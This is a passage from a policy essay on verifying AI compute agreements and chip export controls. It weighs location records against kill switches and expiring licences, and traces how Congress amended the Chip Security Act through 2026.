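Distrust of monitoring can also do harm, because it can push states towards more intrusive or disruptive checks. Barnett considers an agreement in which states ban training above a certain size but keep running existing models. The states would move their larger clusters into monitored data centres and check that nobody used them for banned training. If they doubted the monitoring, they might demand to see every workload. As a last resort, they might switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware had no power.

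An inspector can check a switched-off chip without trusting its firmware or its key, but its owner can't use it for anything, including work that the agreement allows. At $25,000 per chip and a three-year useful life, a state that switched off a million chips would lose about $23 million a day in hardware value. It would also lose whatever people would have gained from using the models those chips could run.

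This could happen even if the monitoring worked well. Suppose each state will accept up to a 2% chance that its rival is cheating, and starts from the earlier example's 10%. Monitoring that catches 90% of violations would reduce the chance to 1.1%, which is low enough. But a state that believed the monitoring caught only 30% would calculate 7.3% and demand a shutdown. Barnett similarly warns, though without numbers, that the perceived chance of subversion may be enough to undermine verification between states.

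In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking compliance. Better verification tools would let states turn the data centres back on. If states had those tools before they needed a treaty, they would lose less by pausing and might be more willing to agree to it.

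Full visibility would avoid the shutdown, but a state would have to let a rival see its companies' models and perhaps its military work. States that refused both options would have no agreement. Barnett considers subverted monitoring reversible, since states could repair or replace the mechanisms. Losing track of existing chips would be harder to reverse, because better monitoring can't help with chips that nobody can find.

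## The argument for starting with monitoring

Governments that lose track of chips may never find them again, which is a good reason to start collecting records soon. A stronger claim is that governments should require records first and leave blocks until later, if they turn out to need them at all. The argument has five premises:

1. Mechanisms that produce records are closer to ready than mechanisms that block chips.
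2. A wrong or hijacked block does more damage than a wrong record.
3. Records show whether governments need blocks, and where.
4. Buyers and rival states accept records more readily.
5. Governments can add blocks later.

The first version of the Chip Security Act came close to this plan. Congress has since changed the bill in ways relevant to several of the argument's premises.

### Which kind is closer to ready

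Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table sorts the on-chip mechanisms.

| Ansari's rating | Evidence from the chip | Restrictions in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | None | None |
| Near-term | Location checks in software; attestation with commercial TEEs | None |
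| Requires R&D | Compute metering; workload attestation; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced in hardware |
| Speculative | None | Limits on connections between chips; approval of training runs by several governments |

The top row is empty because everything Ansari considers deployable today, such as inspections and cloud billing data, works outside the chip. In the lower rows, mechanisms that produce records are rated closer to deployment than those that enforce restrictions only for checking whether a genuine chip replied and roughly where it is. Those checks matter most for export controls. A rule on how much computing a developer may use would have to wait for metering, which has the same rating as an off-switch.

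In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association disputed that monitoring is ahead of enforcement, even for location checks. Its objection has since weakened, because Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately called location tracking feasible, and Nvidia now plans to require overseas neoclouds to use its location software.

Burga's draft export rule for rebuilding.tech also puts location checks first. They could earn the security certificate after 60 days at the earliest, and throttling after ten months. These dates don't show that Burga expected chip makers to finish a secure throttle in ten months, and Burga warns that many promising features still need substantial research. The proposal therefore rewards chip makers for adding features instead of requiring them to, although Burga considers a requirement reasonable for location checks, which can use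 functions that advanced chips already have.

A cruder block could arrive much sooner than Ansari's ratings suggest. Petrie's firmware licence check might take a year or less to deploy. But a licence on a $25,000 chip would attract attackers more determined than the miners who defeated Nvidia's limiter. RAND's 2024 working paper, which Ansari quotes, warns that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

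Blocking mechanisms are less developed mainly because they have to be more secure. A smuggler who can't be penalised has no reason to fake a location record, but has a strong reason to remove a licence check. An imperfect location check is therefore useful against many smugglers, while an imperfect licence check may stop only those who can't buy a way to remove it.

### The damage from a wrong block

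In July 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. The next month Nvidia published a statement opposing such features, which CAIS Action Fund quotes: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because foreign buyers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off. The security concern is still serious, because anyone who gains control of a kill switch can use it against owners who were not its intended targets.

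To shut down honest owners' chips, an attacker would have to take over the licence issuer's computers or force them offline. Stealing the issuer's signing key wouldn't be enough, because the issuer could go on signing licences for those owners. Suppose a million chips run on seven-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates, and attackers keep the issuer offline for ten days. The average chip is then idle for six and a half days. At $23 of hardware value per chip per day, owners lose about $150 million, not counting the harm from interrupted training runs or services that people depend on.

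The issuer's own government could do the same on purpose, for example by refusing renewals to a country during a trade dispute. Countries that fear this might buy their chips elsewhere. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. The result comes from a model rather than observed trade, but it gives a government reason to be careful about a switch that makes its own industry's chips less attractive.

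An attacker who took over a system of location records couldn't disable any chips, but could hide diverted ones, accuse honest owners, or learn where chips are. Exposing locations matters less with timed checks, which according to Burga place a chip only within an area tens to hundreds of miles across. A registry that names each chip's user would reveal much more, and Ansari notes that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse one.

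False alarms are also a bigger problem for mechanisms that enforce restrictions than for those that only produce evidence. Under Burga's draft rule, chip makers should concentrate on avoiding false negatives, in which a chip in a restricted country appears to be somewhere else. A check adjusted this way will wrongly flag more honest owners, which does much more harm if a failed check also locks the chip.

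Throttling, shared signing and reserves of allowance can all reduce the damage from wrongly blocking a chip. AI chips are also already under some outside control even without an off-switch, because their makers sign the firmware. Anyone who misused or stole a signing key could disable any chip whose owner installed their update. But an owner can put off an update, while a chip with an expiring licence will stop if its owner does nothing.

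The premise has a deeper problem because it covers only a block that acts wrongly and a record that is wrong, and omits the case where a record is right but nobody can stop the chip. Suppose a block would make 10,000 diverted chips, worth $25,000 each, useless to their buyer. That would deny the buyer $250 million of hardware. If officials thought the ten-day attack described above had a 5% chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $7.5 million a year, so on those figures the block is well worth the risk.

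Neither figure accounts for the harms people worry about most, such as a hospital losing its AI service or a foreign military training a dangerous model. The premise that a single wrong block is worse than a single wrong record is correct, and it is a good reason to test licensing on a small number of chips before a million depend on it. But it doesn't show that a government is better off without blocks, because that depends on how likely each kind of harm is.

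### Using records to decide where to block

A government that doesn't know where smugglers get their chips has to restrict everyone or guess. Burga's draft rule includes such a guess in its list of less trusted destinations, where ordinary chips would face the lower yearly limit. Burga added India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand to the list because modelling suggested that they might be hotspots for diversion, and proposes to amend it as chips with location checks show where most diversion takes place.

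Monitoring could save honest owners money by helping officials decide where to require licences. Suppose licensing costs owners $200 per chip in lost working time over the chip's life, or $200 million for a million exported chips. If location records showed that 80% of diversion began in two countries holding 200,000 of the chips, officials could require licences only there, at a cost of $40 million.

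Smugglers would probably respond by buying chips in other countries. Burga describes how US restrictions spread, partly for this reason, from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in the January 2025 rules. So record-keeping would have to continue after the blocks were in place, and officials would have to keep revising the list.

Location records are less useful for deciding whether to have blocks at all. Smugglers prefer chips that don't report, so a low number of alerts could mean that there is little diversion or that a good deal of it is going undetected. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China already points to large-scale diversion. A government that considers this unacceptable doesn't need to wait for location records before starting work on a block.

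Without a preset decision rule, officials could also read any result as a reason to wait, taking few alerts as a sign that blocks are unnecessary or many as a sign that monitoring is working. Officials could avoid this by announcing in advance, for example, that if more than 3% of the chips sold to a country go missing within a year, new chips sold there must require an expiring licence to operate. They would also have to count chips that stop replying without explanation as missing, or smugglers could keep the figure below 3% by disconnecting chips.

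### What buyers and rival states will accept

Location checks require a chip's owner to disclose where the chip is, while an off-switch makes the owner dependent on someone else's permission to use it. Most states already accept disclosure in some areas, including nuclear material. Ansari reports that even FlexHEG's designers doubt that fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

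The Chip Security Act's progress fits this premise. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By then the bill focused on detecting diversion, and its supporters were advertising that it had no kill switch. The vote can't show how the committee would have treated a bill with a kill switch, but the sponsors had evidently concluded that the bill was easier to defend without one.

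Those votes came from the country that makes the rules, and China, which would be subject to them, has reacted with hostility. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures to the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). This is weak evidence about China's view of monitoring, because one of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China outright. It does suggest that Beijing doesn't see the package as harmless even with the kill switch removed.

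Some American critics object to location checks as well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that the feature would create vulnerabilities that could compromise the systems the chips power and threaten the security of allied countries that rely on them. The concern is reasonable, since attackers can probe any new code that answers outside messages, but its seriousness depends on the design. A check that uses the chip's existing attestation functions adds less new code than a new tracking system would, and a flaw in it wouldn't automatically let an attacker stop the chip.

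Sellers can also make buyers more willing to accept a mechanism by offering them something in return. Burga's limit for certified chips is eight and a half times the limit for ordinary ones, and some firms would probably accept even an off-switch in exchange for that many more chips. A rival government is harder to persuade this way because it worries that the chips will stop working during a crisis, and a larger supply would only make it more dependent on them.

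The hardest objection to answer is critics' fear that monitoring is the first step towards control, since a government that can identify and contact every chip has part of what it needs to license them. Supporters of starting with monitoring can't easily calm this fear, because they tell buyers that location checks are acceptable since they don't interfere with the chip, but tell security agencies that starting with these checks is safe since blocks can be added later. A buyer who hears both claims has good reason to treat location checks as the beginning of an off-switch.

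A government could reduce the conflict by promising that chips sold without a block will never get one, and that any future block will apply only to new models. Buyers would then know what they were getting. But the promise would rule out the quickest way to add blocks later, a firmware update to chips that owners already have.

### Whether blocks can wait

Governments can require a block in future chips. Adding one to chips already sold is harder, because the owner has to install it, and the smugglers whom officials most want to stop would refuse. If a government waits until it needs a block, it may be able to add one only to existing chips whose owners weren't causing the problem.

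New hardware also takes years to spread. Ansari cites CNAS estimates of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. At that pace, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and January 2035. If governments spent three years monitoring first, it would finish between mid-2035 and January 2038. Ansari gives two dates for when governments could lose their leverage over chipmaking, and after that delay only the fastest development would finish before the later one, 2036.

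The number of chips without an off-switch keeps growing. Suppose the world total, about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, doubles every year. If all new chips had an off-switch from the start of 2027, about 40 million H100-equivalents would still lack one, compared with about 80 million if the change came a year later. If each frontier training system uses 100,000 H100s, that delay would leave enough unrestricted computing for 800 systems instead of 400.

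Rapid growth would also quickly shrink the share of old chips. With the same yearly doubling, seven-eighths of all computing power would have an off-switch three years after the change. That would help more with slowing AI development in general than with preventing one dangerous project, which would need only a small part of the remaining eighth. If chips last three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, the old ones would take about that long to wear out.

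In 2024, CNAS proposed a different order that takes this problem into account. Operating licences delivered through firmware would come early, when they need only deter owners who spend little on tampering. Later chips would have stronger security features built in, but nobody would have to use them immediately. For example, if chips sold from 2028 contained a dormant off-switch, governments that decided in 2031 that they needed it could activate it on three years' worth of chips, instead of having to start with the chips sold that year.

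A dormant switch saves time, but buyers would have to trust that nobody could activate it without the agreed procedure. During the years it was unused, attackers could look for ways to trigger it. Designers would also not learn how the switch behaves in ordinary operation, so its first real test might come in an emergency.

Governments can deploy mechanisms in a different order from the one in which engineers develop them. Ansari names four research priorities: compute metering, proof of training, FlexHEG claims, and licences built into hardware. The first three would produce evidence, while the licences would block chips. All four share many parts, such as a well-protected key and a counter that the owner can't reset, so some of the work on a secure meter would also help engineers develop a secure licence.

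With this separation, much of the argument for starting with monitoring holds. Location checks can come first because they work on existing chips and do little harm when they fail. Those reasons don't support postponing research on blocks, and the years needed to replace hardware are a strong reason not to postpone it. Whether to install a dormant switch in the meantime remains an open choice that depends mostly on how buyers would react.

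### Monitoring that nobody acts on

A record deters a buyer only if the buyer expects a response. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), gives some idea of how large a response Congress would fund. It projects that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Their duties would include finishing the regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and writing reports to Congress.

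If a million exported chips had to reply once a month and 2% failed to for innocent reasons, BIS would have 20,000 missing replies to explain each month, or 2,000 for each of the new employees. Chips in the same building usually fail together, so the number of phone calls would be smaller, but it would still be a lot of work for a team with several other jobs.

The Congressional Budget Office also expects very few additional people and companies to face civil or criminal penalties. It estimates the extra revenue at less than $500,000 over a decade, about the price of 20 chips. It does expect BIS to deny more export licences, and a company that resells chips can't continue for long without new supplies. But fines and licence denials would do little to deter a smuggler who can replace a shell company within days.

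Staff shortages strengthen the case for blocks in one respect. An automatic location lock can stop a diverted chip from working without anyone reviewing the case. If the chip only produces a record, any delay in reviewing it gives the smuggler more time.

But the same office would have to deal with the mistakes. If those 20,000 silent chips stopped working, their owners would all need help from the ten employees at once, and honest companies would have to wait for their chips to come back. If the chips only produced records, the staff shortage would instead mean that the agency failed to stop some smugglers. Nvidia or another chip maker could take over some of the work of handling mistaken blocks, but it would then be deciding which of its own customers could use their chips.

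### How Congress changed the Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It also gave the department one year to assess what else chips should have. The bill required that assessment to cover workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

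Throttling or disabling a smuggled chip would fit that description, although the bill didn't use either word. Officials had to consider whether each method would reduce a chip's performance or introduce new vulnerabilities, and estimate the cost of defeating it on a large scale. If they judged a mechanism appropriate, the department had to require it within two more years. The bill therefore required records first, but it didn't rule out a kill switch and could have led to compulsory blocks within three years of enactment.

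A House redraft followed within ten weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the first deadline to one year, allowed audits and company certifications to count as security mechanisms, and added a clause on kill switches. In August Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have attached the Act to that year's defence bill. The Act didn't become law in 2025.

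Huizenga tried again in June 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares it with the original Senate bill and with the text the committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
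| What can satisfy the requirement | Location verification on the chip | Timed location checks, periodic audits or other mechanisms | Timed location checks, periodic audits, company attestations or other mechanisms |
| Reporting duty | Exporters must report diversion or tampering that they learn of | The final rule must require reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be | The final rule may require such reports |
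| Further mechanisms | Assessment within one year; officials must then require suitable ones within two years | Assessment within two years; officials may then require them within two years | Assessment within two years; officials may then require them within two years |

The "attestations" in Huizenga's amendment are statements by a company, usually one headquartered in the United States, that it can account for all its chips. They are different from the signed statements that chips produce. The amendment lets the requirements vary by region and by company according to the risk of diversion, so Commerce could accept attestations or on-site audits for some buyers and require timed checks from others. That flexibility fits the idea of using records to target stricter measures. It also means that the Chip Security Act could apply to some buyers without requiring any evidence from their chips.

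Making the reporting rule optional may weaken the Act more than extending the deadlines does. Disconnecting a diverted chip is much easier than faking its replies, so a duty to report chips that a mechanism can't account for would cover the smuggler's simplest option. The committee's text required the department to create that duty, but the June amendment let it decide not to.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence. Rehman's more important point is that the delays could add up. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to require the first mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require better ones. CNAS's four years for new hardware to spread would then run to the end of 2034. These dates are upper limits, and Rehman urges readers to press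 officials to move faster.

### What the bill allows officials to disable

Under Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, nothing in the Act may be construed to "direct" the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The Secretary therefore couldn't claim that the Act compels such a requirement, but this wording doesn't prohibit the Secretary from imposing one. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, overstates the provision when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

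Other parts of the amendment might still allow a block. The later assessment must examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and the Secretary may then require the mechanisms it identifies. A separate clause preserves the government's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Burga writes that this law already authorises BIS to set conditions for export licences, and proposes using it to reward chips that can throttle themselves. A future Secretary could try either route, but a chip maker might argue in court that Congress meant the kill-switch clause as a limit, and the outcome would be uncertain.

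The May 2025 bill required officials to determine whether they should modify smuggled chips, and to study workload verification. By June 2026, Congress had removed both requirements. It had narrowed the Act to the question of whether chips have been diverted, and dropped the parts that concerned what people do with them. Because workload verification produces evidence and needn't stop any chip, these cuts weren't simply a choice of monitoring over blocking.

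The bill's amendment counts against the premise that blocks can easily follow records. The original bill provided for that step by requiring a study by a deadline and action on its findings. The amendment keeps a general study but removes the duty to act, and it lets the department waive the whole scheme. To do so, officials would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that other export-control powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips. They would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

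But it is good evidence that legislators find records easier to support. The House committee's vote was unanimous, and the Act's last major obstacle in the Senate was cleared in December 2026. On the 3rd, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills in the annual defence bill and needed only Scott's approval. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

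Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. If it keeps the June wording, Commerce will decide how much monitoring the Act produces, because officials could meet the requirement with audits and leave silent chips unreported. Restoring the committee's reporting rule would require silent chips to be reported without giving anyone the power to stop a chip.
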